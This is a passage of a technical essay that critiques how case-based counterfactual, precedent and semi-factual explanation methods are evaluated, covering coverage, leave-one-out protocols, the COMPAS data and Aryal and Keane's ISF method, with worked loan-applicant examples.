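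Abalone, a dataset of 4,177 shellfish, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Its share of good pairs rounds to zero with exact matching, yet with a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of its cases have a good counterfactual. The Liver dataset reaches only 4% with a slightly looser tolerance of 0.025. (The tolerance is itself a choice that can raise or lower coverage, so a coverage figure should always come with one.)

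### From 11% to 94%

In the second experiment, Keane and Smyth counted cases rather than pairs. Across five datasets, with a tolerance of 1–2%, about 11% of cases on average had a good counterfactual among the existing cases.

The generating method copies feature changes from stored pairs. Its average coverage was just over 40% without the adaptation step and just under 94% with it. In a Wine dataset of 6,400 cases, only 6% had a good counterfactual to begin with. Using 559 stored explanation cases, the method reached almost 90% coverage.

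Keane and Smyth searched all the other cases for a counterfactual when they measured the baseline, but they tested the new method with 10-fold cross-validation, which let it draw on only 90% of the data. This puts the new method at a disadvantage. A stored pair can be used only if neither of its members is among the queries, so about 81% of the pairs remain, and the adaptation step has fewer values to try.

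The effect on the main result is small. If the baseline had also used ten folds, a case with only one good counterfactual would still have had it available about 90% of the time, and a case with several would have been more likely to keep at least one. The baseline would have fallen from 11% to about 10% at worst, so the reported gain is probably a little too small.

More importantly, the two methods define success differently. The baseline needs a real case that differs from the query on no more than two features. The generating method changes no more than two features by construction, so it can fail only if the model's predicted class stays the same. With adaptation, it gets many attempts, one for each neighbour in the target class until the predicted class changes. Keane and Smyth note that drawing values from every other class would make success even more likely. The 94% therefore measures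 how often at least one candidate from a possibly long list changed the predicted class, while the 11% measures how often a suitable real case was available.

### Averages over the queries that have an explanation

Keane and Smyth also checked whether the generated counterfactuals were close to their queries. They divided the average distance of the generated counterfactuals by the average distance in the baseline, so a ratio above 1 means the generated ones were farther away. The ratio averaged about 1.2 before adaptation, with a high of about 1.55 on the Liver dataset. For counterfactuals from the adaptation step, it averaged about 1.1 and was below 1 in three of the five datasets. When they used the closer counterfactual wherever both steps succeeded, the ratio was below 1 in all five.

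The baseline average includes only the roughly 11% of cases that had a good counterfactual. These are probably the easy ones, because a case that differs from a member of another class on only one or two features is likely to be close to the boundary. The generating method's average also includes cases that had no good counterfactual before, which are likely to need larger changes. This pushes the ratio up and makes the method look worse than it is.

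This effect can be strong, as the loan applicants show. With the distance limit of 2, the baseline covers only the applicants at 4 and 6, and its mean distance is 2. A generating method that places each counterfactual just across the boundary at 5 has a distance of 1 for these two applicants. But it also explains the other five, which raises its mean distance to about 2.43. (The limit does not apply to the generated counterfactuals here, just as Keane and Smyth's limit on features did not restrict their distance.) The ratio of the means is 1.21, so the generating method appears to be 21% worse.

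Taking the closer of two counterfactuals pushes the ratio the other way, because this choice can never increase the distance. This is fair if the finished system would make the same choice, but the baseline should then also use each case's closest good counterfactual, not an average over all of them. The easiest way to avoid these problems is to report the distances for the queries that both methods explain, and each method's coverage separately.

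### The size of the reference set

The ten-fold design made little difference to Keane and Smyth's conclusion because the gap between the methods was so large, but it can matter a lot when the gap is small. Suppose the bank sets aside the applicants at 2, 4 and 6 as queries and keeps 1, 3, 7 and 9 as the reference set. The nearest unlike neighbours of the three queries are now at distances of 5, 3 and 3, compared with 4, 2 and 2 in the leave-one-out run. Two of these queries had a good counterfactual in that run and now none has, although only the reference set has changed.

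For a fixed set of queries, adding cases to the reference set can never reduce coverage. But leave-one-out coverage of a whole dataset can fall, because each new case is also a new query. If the bank adds a successful applicant at 8, nobody loses an explanation, but coverage drops from 2/7 to 2/8 because the new applicant has no good counterfactual.

As a dataset grows, the distance from a query to its nearest like neighbour shrinks towards zero, while the distance to its nearest unlike neighbour approaches the gap between the query and the region where the other outcome occurs. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants with scores spread evenly between 1 and 9, and refuses everyone below 5. The applicant at 2 now has a nearest like neighbour about 0.004 away, compared with 1 in the original data. The nearest unlike neighbour is just above 5, about 3.01 away instead of 4, and that distance cannot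 fall below 3 however many people apply.

The mean of these gaps across all seven original applicants is 17/7, or 2.43, the same as the mean for the generating method that places counterfactuals just across the boundary. So when the model's boundary matches the real one, some of the advantage that generating methods have on distance is due to the dataset being small. Retrieval would catch up if the bank had enough applicants.

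It may need a great many cases, however. If cases are spread evenly over $d$ features, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. Halving that distance takes twice as many cases with one feature, but $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times as many with twelve. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, and their features are often correlated, which makes the problem milder.

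The gap also disappears if the classes overlap. Suppose the bank sometimes grants loans to people with low scores for reasons missing from the data. As the dataset grows, every refused applicant will eventually have a successful one nearby. Distance and coverage will then both look excellent, even though applicants can't learn from the counterfactuals what to change.

Comparing coverage between datasets of different sizes is therefore risky. It would be better to measure coverage at several reference set sizes and look at the trend. The curve Leake and Wilson fitted to their estimates might work here too, and its ceiling $c$ would depend less on the number of cases collected. For new applicants with evenly spread scores, coverage under the distance limit of 2 is 25% with the original seven applicants on file. It rises towards 50% as the file grows, but no further, because applicants who score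 below 3 or above 7 are too far from the boundary.

### Precedents, landmarks and consistency

If an instance at 4 is a counterfactual for one at 6, the reverse is also true, but precedents generally work in only one direction. A loan granted to an applicant at 6 supports granting one to an applicant at 7, but a loan granted at 7 is little reason to grant one at 6.

Research on AI and law has studied this relation in detail. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that one can treat a model's training data as a body of legal cases and ask how far they bind later decisions. The formal definitions here come from van Woerkom's 2025 thesis, which has the same main title. The thesis orders the values of each feature by which outcome they favour. A stored case then *forces* the outcome of a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that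 outcome on every feature.

A *landmark* is a case whose own outcome the rest of the case base does not force. In symbols, a case with facts $X$ and outcome $s$ is a landmark of $C$ if

$$C\setminus\{(X,s)\}\ \text{does not force outcome } s \text{ for } X$$

Finding landmarks is another leave-one-out test. A landmark is a query with no supporting precedent among the other cases, so the explanatory coverage of precedents is the share of cases that are not landmarks. Landmarks resemble Smyth and Keane's pivotal cases because the rest of the case base cannot replace them. Van Woerkom proves that the landmarks alone force every outcome that the full case base forces. Duplicates have to be removed before counting, since two identical cases with the same outcome force each other's outcome and neither would be a landmark.

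Among the seven applicants, the refusal at 4 forces refusals at 1, 2 and 3, and the loan at 6 forces loans at 7 and 9. The landmarks are 4 and 6, so precedents cover 5/7 of the applicants, the same five who had no good counterfactual. The match would be less neat with more features, but the tendency makes sense because precedents are easiest to find for clear cases and close counterfactuals for borderline ones.

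A case is *inconsistent* if the case base also forces the opposite outcome for it. Van Woerkom measures the consistency of a case base as the percentage of its cases that are consistent. All seven applicants' cases are consistent. Suppose the bank then refuses an eighth applicant, who scored 8. This refusal forces refusals at 6 and 7, where the bank granted loans, and those loans force a loan at 8. Three of the eight cases are now inconsistent, so consistency falls to 62.5%. Coverage, the share of decisions the bank can explain by precedent, still rises from 5/7 to 6/8, because the refusal at 4 now has a supporting precedent at 8.

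Something similar happens on a much larger scale in the COMPAS data. COMPAS is a program that assesses the risk of reoffending. The dataset, which Angwin and colleagues published in 2016, records whether people in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. After removing duplicates, van Woerkom had 5,873 cases, described by age, sex, severity of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and prior offences. Only 88 are landmarks, so 98.5% of the cases have a supporting precedent. But only 473 cases, or 8.1%, are consistent, because the other 5,400 also have a precedent for the opposite outcome.

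A few unusual people cause most of the contradictions. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, anybody with a milder record on every feature should not have reoffended either, so his case forces the outcome of 4,036 others, and that outcome is wrong for 1,765 of them. Another is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did reoffend. Her case forces the wrong outcome for 2,296 people who did not.

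Van Woerkom's explanation is that reoffending does not follow precedent, since one person's behaviour doesn't bind anyone else. To test this, he reduced the data to age and number of prior offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4.2% with the real outcomes to 100% with the rule's predictions.

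The table shows these results alongside those for three largely synthetic datasets. The coverage column is calculated from the number of landmarks. For all three synthetic datasets, consistency depends on whether van Woerkom ordered the feature values by their correlation with the outcome or by logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all features together.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Coverage by precedents | Consistency |
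|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,873 | 88 | 98.5% | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and prior offences only | 1,342 | 12 | 99.1% | 4.2% |
| The same features, outcomes set by the rule | 907 | 6 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Mushrooms (correlation) | 8,124 | 23 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Mushrooms (logistic regression) | 8,124 | 23 | 99.7% | 100% |
| University admissions (correlation) | 500 | 41 | 91.8% | 80.2% |
| University admissions (logistic regression) | 500 | 90 | 82.0% | 91.2% |
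| Telephone customers (correlation) | 7,010 | 1,259 | 82.0% | 59.2% |
| Telephone customers (logistic regression) | 7,010 | 6,009 | 14.3% | 95.6% |

Van Woerkom takes the higher consistency under logistic regression as a sign that logistic regression orders the values better. That may be right, but coverage for the telephone customers also falls from 82% to 14%. When most cases have no bearing on each other, contradictions are less likely. High consistency is stronger evidence of a good ordering when coverage is also high, as it is for the mushrooms.

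Even if every stored case had a precedent among the others, a new case might still lack one. Van Woerkom calls a case base *complete* if it forces an outcome for every possible case. The rule-based data have 99.3% leave-one-out coverage, but they contain no precedent for an 80-year-old with six prior offences. The rule predicts that this person will reoffend, but among people on file with six or fewer prior offences, the oldest who reoffended is 75. Van Woerkom proves that no finite case base can be complete for these two features if they have no upper limit, because a new person could always be older than everyone on file who reoffended and have more prior offences than everyone on file who did not. If all ages from 100 upwards count as the same value, adding one person of that age with four prior offences, labelled as reoffending, makes the case base complete.

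## Comparing "even if" explanation methods with every instance as a query

A semi-factual method has to choose which case to present, whereas a precedent only has to exist. A refused applicant may have thousands of other refusals on file, and almost any of them could be used in an "even if" explanation. Aryal and Keane's 2023 benchmark compared five ways of choosing, with every instance as a query. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (Aryal and Keane, 2024) compared eight methods by five-fold cross-validation instead. Aryal and Keane returned to leave-one-out in 2026 to test a new method, Informative Semi-Factuals (ISF).

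| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | leave-one-out | five-fold | leave-one-out |
| Methods | five, all retrieval | eight, three of them retrieval | ISF against the best output of the same eight |
| Datasets | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Queries | 107,462 | not stated | 38,223 |
| Measures | 6 | 5 | 4, plus a test for one pattern |

The 2026 run left out the two largest datasets, which supplied 64% of the queries in 2023. The sizes of the other five add up to 38,223, but the captions in the 2026 paper give 38,233, which is probably a typing error.

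### How the 2023 methods choose

Three of the five methods are variants of KLEOR (Knowledge-Light Explanation-Oriented Retrieval), which Cummins and Bridge published in 2006. All three use a counterfactual as a guide. The simplest, Sim-Miss, is the method that could return a query as its own semi-factual if the evaluator forgot to remove it. With $nun$ for the nearest unlike neighbour and $G$ for the other instances of the query's class, its formula is

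$$\text{Sim-Miss}(q)=\arg\max_{x\in G}\ \mathrm{Sim}(x,nun)$$

For the refused applicants at 1, 2 and 3, the nearest unlike neighbour is 6, so Sim-Miss returns 4 each time. With several features, the instance closest to the unlike neighbour may not lie between it and the query at all. The Global-Sim variant therefore adds a condition:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(q,x)>\mathrm{Sim}(q,nun)$$

The semi-factual must be more similar to the query than the unlike neighbour is. Attr-Sim makes this comparison separately for each feature and favours instances that meet the requirement on as many features as possible.

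Stricter conditions can leave a query without any explanation. When Cummins and Bridge tested the variants on a single dataset, Sim-Miss had the best coverage, as expected. Attr-Sim had better coverage than Global-Sim, which was less predictable.

The Local-Region method, from Nugent and colleagues, fits a logistic regression to the instances around the query and returns the instance of the query's class to which this model gives the most marginal probability. Aryal and Keane required at least 200 instances from each class for the local model. The Pima Diabetes dataset can't meet this requirement because it has only 392 instances in two classes. On German Credit, which has 1,000 instances, the region would hardly be local because it would cover at least 40% of the data.

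Aryal and Keane added the fifth method, Most Distant Neighbour (MDN), as a simple benchmark. It ignores the other class and looks for an instance that resembles the query on many features but lies far away on one, the *key feature*. Its score for a candidate $x$ and key feature $f$ is

$$\mathrm{sfs}(q,x,f)=\frac{\mathrm{same}(q,x)}{F}+\frac{|q_f-x_f|}{\max_{z\in S}|q_f-z_f|}$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, and $\mathrm{same}(q,x)$ is the number on which $q$ and $x$ agree. $S$ contains the instances of the query's class that lie on the same side of the query as $x$ on feature $f$ (higher or lower). The method tries every feature in both directions and returns the instance with the highest score.

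The second term compares a candidate only with others on the same side. For the applicant at 2, the farthest refusals are at 4 on the higher side and at 1 on the lower side. Both score 1, although the one at 4 is twice as far away.

MDN is also fairly safe from an easy mistake in leave-one-out evaluation, which is forgetting to remove the query. The query would match itself on every feature at distance zero, so it would score 1. The farthest instance on any feature scores at least 1, so the query could at most tie for the highest score.

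### What the 2023 measures reward

| Measure | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to query | straight-line distance from query to semi-factual | higher |
| Neighbours passed | share of the dataset that lies nearer to the query than the semi-factual does | higher |
| Distance to query's class | Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the class's features vary together | lower |
| Distance to unlike neighbour | straight-line distance from semi-factual to $nun$ | lower |
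| MDN distance | the sfs score above | higher |
| Sparsity | share of semi-factuals that differ from the query on one feature, on two, or on more | more at one |

MDN ranked first on distance to the query, neighbours passed and MDN distance, and Local-Region was a close second. MDN's semi-factuals were the farthest from the query on four of the seven datasets and passed the most neighbours on three. The KLEOR variants did relatively well on distance to the unlike neighbour.

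Most of this follows from how the methods work. MDN selects by the MDN distance and KLEOR by closeness to the unlike neighbour, as Aryal and Keane acknowledge. The seven loan applicants show the same pattern. The table below compares Sim-Miss with MDN, with MDN's ties broken in favour of the larger distance.

| | Sim-Miss | MDN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to query | 1.71 | 2.57 |
| Mean distance to unlike neighbour | 2.29 | 3.71 |
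| Semi-factuals closer to the boundary than the query | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Each method scores best on its own measure. The measure in the last row is closer to what an applicant would care about. For the refused applicant at 3, MDN gives the explanation "Even if your score had been 1, you would still have been refused." This is true, but nobody would have expected a lower score to help. It still gets a better distance score than the Sim-Miss explanation, which uses the refusal at 4.

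No other retrieval method should be able to beat MDN on the MDN distance, since MDN searches the whole class for the highest score. Aryal and Keane report that the older methods mostly scored lower, "except for the HELOC dataset", which concerns home equity loans. A tie on that dataset would be consistent with how MDN works, but if another method scored higher, the evaluation must have computed the score differently from MDN itself.

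The measures that MDN was not designed for are more informative. MDN ranked fourth of five on distance to the query's class, probably because it picks outliers. It did worst on sparsity, and on three datasets all its semi-factuals fell into the category with the most feature differences.

This follows from the formula. Suppose a dataset has 20 features. Candidate A agrees with the query on 19 of them and lies halfway to the extreme on the last, so its score is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. Candidate B agrees on only 10 features but is the farthest instance on one of the others, so its score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. B has the higher score, so the customer gets an explanation that differs from the query on ten features.

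Aryal and Keane suggested giving more weight to agreement, and did so in 2024 with a revised score:

$$\mathrm{sfs}_{v2}(q,x,f)=\frac{\mathrm{sfs}(q,x,f)}{F-\mathrm{same}(q,x)}$$

With the revised formula, A scores 1.45 and B only 0.15. But failing to exclude the query is a bigger problem than with the original formula, because the denominator is zero for the query itself and for any instance that matches it on every feature. A program has to skip those instances explicitly.

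### Eight methods and five folds

The 2024 comparison asked whether a method needs a counterfactual as a guide to find good semi-factuals. It kept Local-Region, MDN and the Attr-Sim version of KLEOR, and added five generating methods:

- DSER, which its inventors designed to explain why a model declines to make a prediction, searches for a semi-factual that changes few features.
- S-GEN looks for changes that would benefit someone who already has a good outcome, such as the same loan at a lower interest rate.
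- PIECE takes features of the query that would be unusual in the other class and makes them normal one at a time, stopping just before the class changes.
- C2C-VAE uses a neural network to construct a counterfactual and then moves part of the way towards it.
- DiCE is a popular counterfactual generator, here set to keep the query's class.

Four of the eight methods, KLEOR, PIECE, C2C-VAE and DiCE, use counterfactuals as guides. The overall ranking alternated between guided and unguided methods, with MDN first, C2C-VAE second and Local-Region third. Aryal and Keane concluded that counterfactual guidance does not determine which method does best.

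Two of the five measures, distance and sparsity, carried over from 2023, although sparsity became one divided by the number of changed features. Plausibility was the usual distance to the nearest training instance. Confusability compared a semi-factual's distances from the two classes, and semi-factuals that clearly belonged to the query's class scored lower. Robustness was the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the query, across 100 slight changes to the query.

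The table gives the scores for the Diabetes dataset, which has eight features. Aryal and Keane scaled the values to lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Distance (higher is better) | Plausibility (lower) | Confusability (lower) | Robustness (higher) | Sparsity (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.321 | 0.548 | 0.14 |
| Local-Region | 0.650 | 0.258 | 0.913 | 1 | 0.13 |
| KLEOR | 0.363 | 0.193 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.12 |
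| DSER | 0.026 | 0.267 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.95 |
| S-GEN | 0.500 | 0.261 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.16 |
| PIECE | 0.141 | 0.254 | 0.719 | 0.953 | 0.93 |
| C2C-VAE | 0.451 | 0.158 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| DiCE | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.38 |

DSER nearly always changes a single feature, but by so little that the explanation is almost a copy of the query, as in "even if you had earned ten dollars more." Semi-factuals of this kind do very well on two of the five measures. C2C-VAE has a sparsity of 0.125, or 1/8, which means it changes all eight features.

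The new scoring formula only partly fixed MDN's sparsity. MDN scored 0.14, or about seven changed features out of eight, and 0.09 on HELOC, or about 11 out of 20. Sparsity is hard to improve because sparse pairs are rare in real data, as Keane and Smyth found for counterfactuals. Even with MDN's tolerance of 20% of a standard deviation, two random people match on a normally distributed feature only about 11% of the time. A method that retrieves real instances therefore usually has no sparse semi-factual to find, whatever formula it uses.

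Robustness also depends on whether a method retrieves or generates its explanations. When the query changes slightly, a method that generates explanations can change its explanation slightly too. A retrieval method returns either the same instance or a different one some distance away, and that distance is large relative to the change in the query. KLEOR, a retrieval method, had the lowest possible robustness score on six of the seven datasets.

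The 200-instance minimum may explain Local-Region's perfect robustness on Diabetes, which looks like an exception. If the method used all the data because it couldn't find 200 instances per class, it would fit the same "local" model for every query. It could then return the same marginal instance for every query in a class, which would make it perfectly robust.

The plausibility scores are also puzzling. A retrieved instance should score exactly zero, yet MDN scored 0.223, KLEOR 0.193 and Local-Region 0.258, and C2C-VAE, which generates instances, beat all three. The program probably measured the distance to the nearest *other* instance. That is a sensible way to detect outliers, but it needs care when comparing methods that retrieve instances with methods that generate them. If the program always discarded the closest point, it would discard a real neighbour of a generated semi-factual,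 but for a retrieved one it would discard only the instance itself.

### Why the protocol can't explain the different rankings

MDN had the best average rank for distance in 2023 but ranked fourth in 2024. On six of the seven datasets in 2024, Local-Region's semi-factuals were farther from the query than MDN's. MDN's lower rank in 2024 does not necessarily mean that leave-one-out had made it look better than it was.

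The protocol could have had an effect in that direction. Five-fold evaluation leaves only 80% of the data to search, and a smaller set can't contain a more distant instance than the full one. Suppose the applicants at 1 and 4 fall into the same fold. The most distant refusal available to the applicant at 4 is then at 2 instead of 1, and the distance drops from 3 to 2. (This is the reverse of what happens with nearest unlike neighbours.)

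But the revised formula would also reduce MDN's distances, because it accepts shorter distances in exchange for agreement on other features. The 2024 evaluation also compared MDN with methods that generate instances, several of which can go farther from the query than any real instance does. Separating these effects would require running the 2023 formula under five-fold evaluation and the 2024 formula under leave-one-out, with the same competitors. Aryal and Keane were not trying to compare protocols and did not do this.

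Even methods that kept the same name changed from one paper to the next. PIECE originally used a neural network that generates images. For tabular data, Aryal and Keane replaced the network with gamma distributions in 2024 and with beta and categorical distributions in 2026. They tuned DSER's rejection threshold by a search in 2024 and fixed it at 0.4 in 2026.

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, see this as a general problem in research on counterfactuals. Benchmarks often use different versions of the same methods and measures, which makes reliable comparison impossible. Their experiments on image counterfactuals also show that a method's ranking can depend heavily on the measure. On handwritten digits, one method had the best average on one plausibility measure and the worst on another.

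### Informative Semi-Factuals

The 2026 method, ISF, adds a reason to the semi-factual. In Aryal and Keane's example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of 20,000 dollars. An ordinary semi-factual would be that he would have succeeded even if he had asked for 65,000 dollars. ISF adds that this is because his credit score is good enough. The loan amount is the key feature, and Aryal and Keane call the credit score a *hidden feature*.

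For each possible key feature $k$, a genetic algorithm looks for synthetic instances that do well on two objectives:

$$\text{maximise } |x^k-q^k|\qquad\text{minimise } \sum_{i\neq k}|x^i-q^i|$$

The first objective moves the semi-factual as far as possible on the key feature, and the second keeps everything else as it was. The semi-factual must also meet two constraints. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, must put it in the query's class, and a density model must assign it about the same probability as typical data.

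ISF then moves from the query to each candidate in small steps. At each step it measures how much every feature contributes, using SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the features. As Mark's loan grows, the loan amount contributes less and less to keeping him in the accepted class, while his unchanged credit score contributes more. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern. ISF chooses the candidate whose key feature's contribution falls most consistently and gives the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the reason.

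Before building ISF, they looked for the pattern in 10,300 of the best semi-factuals from the eight older methods and found it in 9,175, or 89%. They took this as evidence that the pattern is a property of good semi-factuals. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested bad ones, because the pattern may be easy to satisfy. Their definition requires the key feature's contribution to fall, but the hidden feature only has to be the one with the largest upward trend, and some feature will always meet that condition. Even if that trend also had to be positive, at least one of the four other features in the Blood Alcohol dataset would rise 94% of the time, assuming each feature were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. With the 19 other features in German Credit or HELOC, at least one rise would be almost certain.

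The trend measure also ignores how much a feature's contribution changes. Aryal and Keane define the trend as an integral that reduces to the total change in that contribution, but they compute it with Kendall's tau. Tau measures only how consistently the contribution rises or falls, so a tiny but steady decline gets the strongest possible score.

In the first 2026 experiment, almost all of ISF's semi-factuals had the seesaw pattern on four of the five datasets, and ISF beat the older methods on all five. Since ISF selects candidates for this pattern, the result mainly confirms that the algorithm works as intended.

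The second experiment measured distance, plausibility, sparsity and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is the ratio behind the 2024 confusability score, reversed so that higher is better. ISF scored best on sparsity and trustworthiness on every dataset, and on distance and plausibility on most. Distance and sparsity correspond closely to ISF's two objectives. ISF must also produce instances that are probable under the density model, which gives it an obvious advantage on plausibility, although the two measures are not the same.

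The experiment didn't measure robustness, although Aryal and Keane list it in their appendix among the measures for the earlier test. Checking it would have been useful because ISF's genetic algorithm starts from random candidates and might give two nearly identical customers quite different explanations.

### Competing with the best of eight

For each query, Aryal and Keane ran all eight older methods and compared ISF's semi-factual with the best one those methods produced. In the earlier test, according to their appendix, they chose the best by adding up each semi-factual's scores on all the measures and taking the highest total. They presumably used much the same rule here.

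This comparison puts ISF at a disadvantage in one way. For each query, ISF is compared with the best of eight results, chosen using largely the same measures that are then used to evaluate it. ISF selects its own output by the seesaw pattern instead. An advantage over this baseline is therefore more impressive than an advantage over any one method's average.

However, the method with the highest total often isn't the best on any single measure. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on distance and 0.2 on sparsity, B scores 0.2 and 1.0, and C scores 0.7 and 0.6. C has the highest total, so it represents the group. A new method that scores 0.75 and 0.65 beats C on both measures, although A is still better on distance and B on sparsity. So even with ISF's results, an older method could still beat it on any particular measure. In 2024, DSER had scored between 0.85 and 0.99 for sparsity on all seven datasets.

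The design also doesn't show which methods supplied the winning semi-factuals, so a bank choosing between ISF and MDN can't use these averages to compare them.

### Two details that could change the scores

Aryal and Keane don't say in the paper or its appendix whether they retrained the random forest for each query, or whether the query counted as a known instance when they computed plausibility. We need to know both to interpret the 2026 results. They refer readers to source code, but web searches turned up no public repository.

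The amount of computation doesn't settle the first question, because the experiment already required so much. Refitting would have meant training 38,223 random forests, but ISF runs its genetic algorithm once per feature for every query, with 50 candidates over 100 generations. That adds up to about half a million runs and 2.6 billion candidates across the five datasets.

For a retrieved semi-factual, neither detail matters much. The dataset already records its class, so the method doesn't need a model to check it. The semi-factual's plausibility score is zero with or without the query. If the program instead measures the distance to the nearest other instance, the query affects the score only if it is that instance, which is unlikely when the method picks semi-factuals far from the query.

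A sparse synthetic semi-factual depends much more on both. Only the model can determine its class, and the model may have learned from the query to assign that region to the query's class. If the bank's classifier copies the decision for the nearest applicant on file, it refuses someone with a score of 4.8 because the applicant at 4 is closest. Without the applicant at 4, the closest is the one at 6, and the classifier grants the loan. So "even if your score had been 4.8" is a valid semi-factual for the applicant at 4 only if the model was trained on that applicant.

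Counting the query as known improved the plausibility score with one feature, and the effect can be much larger with many. Suppose a dataset has 20 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ISF changes one of them by 0.5. The semi-factual is then 0.5 from the query. A real customer who differs from the semi-factual by 0.25 on every feature is $0.25\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.12, away from it. If that customer is the nearest known instance other than the query, counting the query cuts the plausibility score by more than half. Even if ISF changed the feature by its full range, the query might still be the nearest known instance, at a distance of 1.

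Trustworthiness could improve for the same reason, because it rises as the semi-factual gets closer to the query's class, which includes the query. The generating methods in the group of eight would benefit too, but ISF would probably gain the most because its semi-factuals are the sparsest. Whether the query counts as known would not affect ISF's results on distance and sparsity.

The five-fold evaluation in 2024 avoided this problem because it kept each query in a separate fold from the training instances. DSER's scores are consistent with this. Its semi-factuals for Diabetes were very close to their queries, so its plausibility score should have been nearly perfect if the queries had counted as known instances. But MDN, KLEOR and C2C-VAE all had better plausibility scores.

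### What 30 people preferred

Aryal and Keane also ran two user studies, with 15 participants each. Every participant saw 32 loan scenarios, half accepted and half refused, and chose which of two explanations was more useful to the customer. The scenarios came from the German Credit data, reduced from 20 features to five.

In the first study, one explanation was a bare semi-factual and the other added a hidden feature. In a typical example, a customer learned that the bank would have accepted her application even if she had increased the duration to 55 months, "because your Amount is $2063". The second study left out the hidden features and compared semi-factuals that ISF rated as good with ones it rated as bad.

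| Participants preferred | Loan accepted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a hidden feature | 69% | 80% |
| Semi-factual that ISF rated as good | 69% | 81% |

Aryal and Keane report p < 0.0001 for the first study. Each percentage in that study is based on 240 choices made by only 15 people, so a test that treats every choice as independent overstates the evidence.

The first study shows that people like to get a reason, but not that they like ISF's reason in particular, because no scenario offered a randomly picked feature as an alternative. Some of ISF's reasons are also not obviously helpful. One refused customer learned that even a much smaller loan would have failed "because your Age is 57", which she can't change.

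In the second study, the good semi-factuals had both a stronger seesaw pattern and a larger change to the key feature. In one pair, about a customer with four existing loans, the choice was between "even if you decrease your Existing Loans to 2" and the same sentence with 3. Participants could see the difference in size but not the pattern, so the simplest interpretation is that they preferred larger changes. This gives some direct support to distance as a measure of quality, an assumption behind the computational comparisons since 2023.

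Both studies tested which of ISF's explanations participants preferred. The participants never saw a semi-factual from MDN or KLEOR, and their choices can't show whether the random forest or the plausibility score had access to the query.

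## Queries the model was trained on

Removing an applicant from the reference set stops an explanation method from returning that applicant, but it doesn't change a classifier the bank has already trained. The applicant may have affected that classifier's decision boundary. This matters for any method that uses the classifier, as generating methods do, but not for one that only retrieves instances by their recorded class.

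### A threshold between the classes

Suppose the bank's classifier is a threshold midway between the highest refused score and the lowest accepted score. For the seven applicants, the threshold is 5, and a method that generates each counterfactual just across it has a mean distance of 17/7, or 2.43, as before.

This is the fixed-model result, because the threshold stays at 5 whichever applicant is the query. In refitted leave-one-out, the bank sets the threshold again from the other six applicants.

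| Query | Threshold without the query | Distance, fixed model | Distance, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any other | 5 | unchanged | unchanged |

The mean falls to 16/7, or 2.29. Training on the applicants at 4 and 6 had kept the threshold farther from each of them. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) describes this as a general tendency of training, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training points, so new points tend to lie closer to it.

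The longer distances under the fixed model make counterfactuals look slightly worse, and semi-factuals slightly better, than they would for a new applicant at 4.

With this classifier, the effect would nearly disappear in a large dataset, because only two applicants set the threshold, regardless of the dataset's size. More flexible models can fit the boundary to every instance.

### Models that memorise

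Suppose the bank refuses an eighth applicant, who scored 8.2, for a reason missing from the data. Its classifier now copies the decision for the applicant on file with the nearest score, so with all eight on file it classifies all of them correctly. It also refuses anyone who scores between 7.6 and 8.6, in the middle of a range where everyone else is accepted.

If the bank removes the applicant at 8.2, the nearest remaining applicant is at 9, and the classifier grants the loan. If it removes the applicant at 9 instead, the nearest is at 8.2, and the classifier refuses the loan. So the refitted evaluation contains two errors in eight, or 25%, and the fixed-model evaluation contains none.

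Refitting a nearest-neighbour classifier only requires deleting the row. The error occurs when the explanation method and the classifier have separate copies of the data and the evaluator deletes the row from only one of them.

A random forest is nearly as bad. Each of its trees trains on a *bootstrap sample*, which consists of $n$ random draws from the $n$ training instances, with repeats allowed. The chance that a particular instance is in the sample is

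$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx 0.632$$

If the trees are fully grown, meaning that they split until every leaf contains a single class, each tree that trained on the query returns the query's recorded label. This assumes that no other instance has the same features and a different label. For the remaining 37% of trees, the query is a new instance. If a share $p$ of those trees vote for the recorded label, about $0.632+0.368p$ of the whole forest does.

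| Trees that have not seen the query | Whole forest |
|---|---|
| 90% vote for the recorded label | 96% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 0% | 63% |

In the last two rows, the trees that haven't seen the query would misclassify it, but the forest still classifies it correctly by a comfortable majority. With 100 trees, the chance that a query is in fewer than half of the samples is well under 1%, so almost every error disappears from the evaluation. The evaluator therefore rarely sees how the method explains a wrong decision, which is probably when a customer most needs an explanation.

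The inflated votes also affect methods that use the model's confidence. DSER, for example, explains why a model declined to make a prediction. The loss function that Aryal and Keane give for it requires a semi-factual to be uncertain, but less uncertain than the query. If the model was trained on the query, its confidence may be too high for it to have declined.

The 2026 evaluation of ISF also used a random forest. If Aryal and Keane trained it once on all the data and let the trees grow fully, its predictions would have matched the recorded labels for nearly every query.

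### Explaining the record or the prediction

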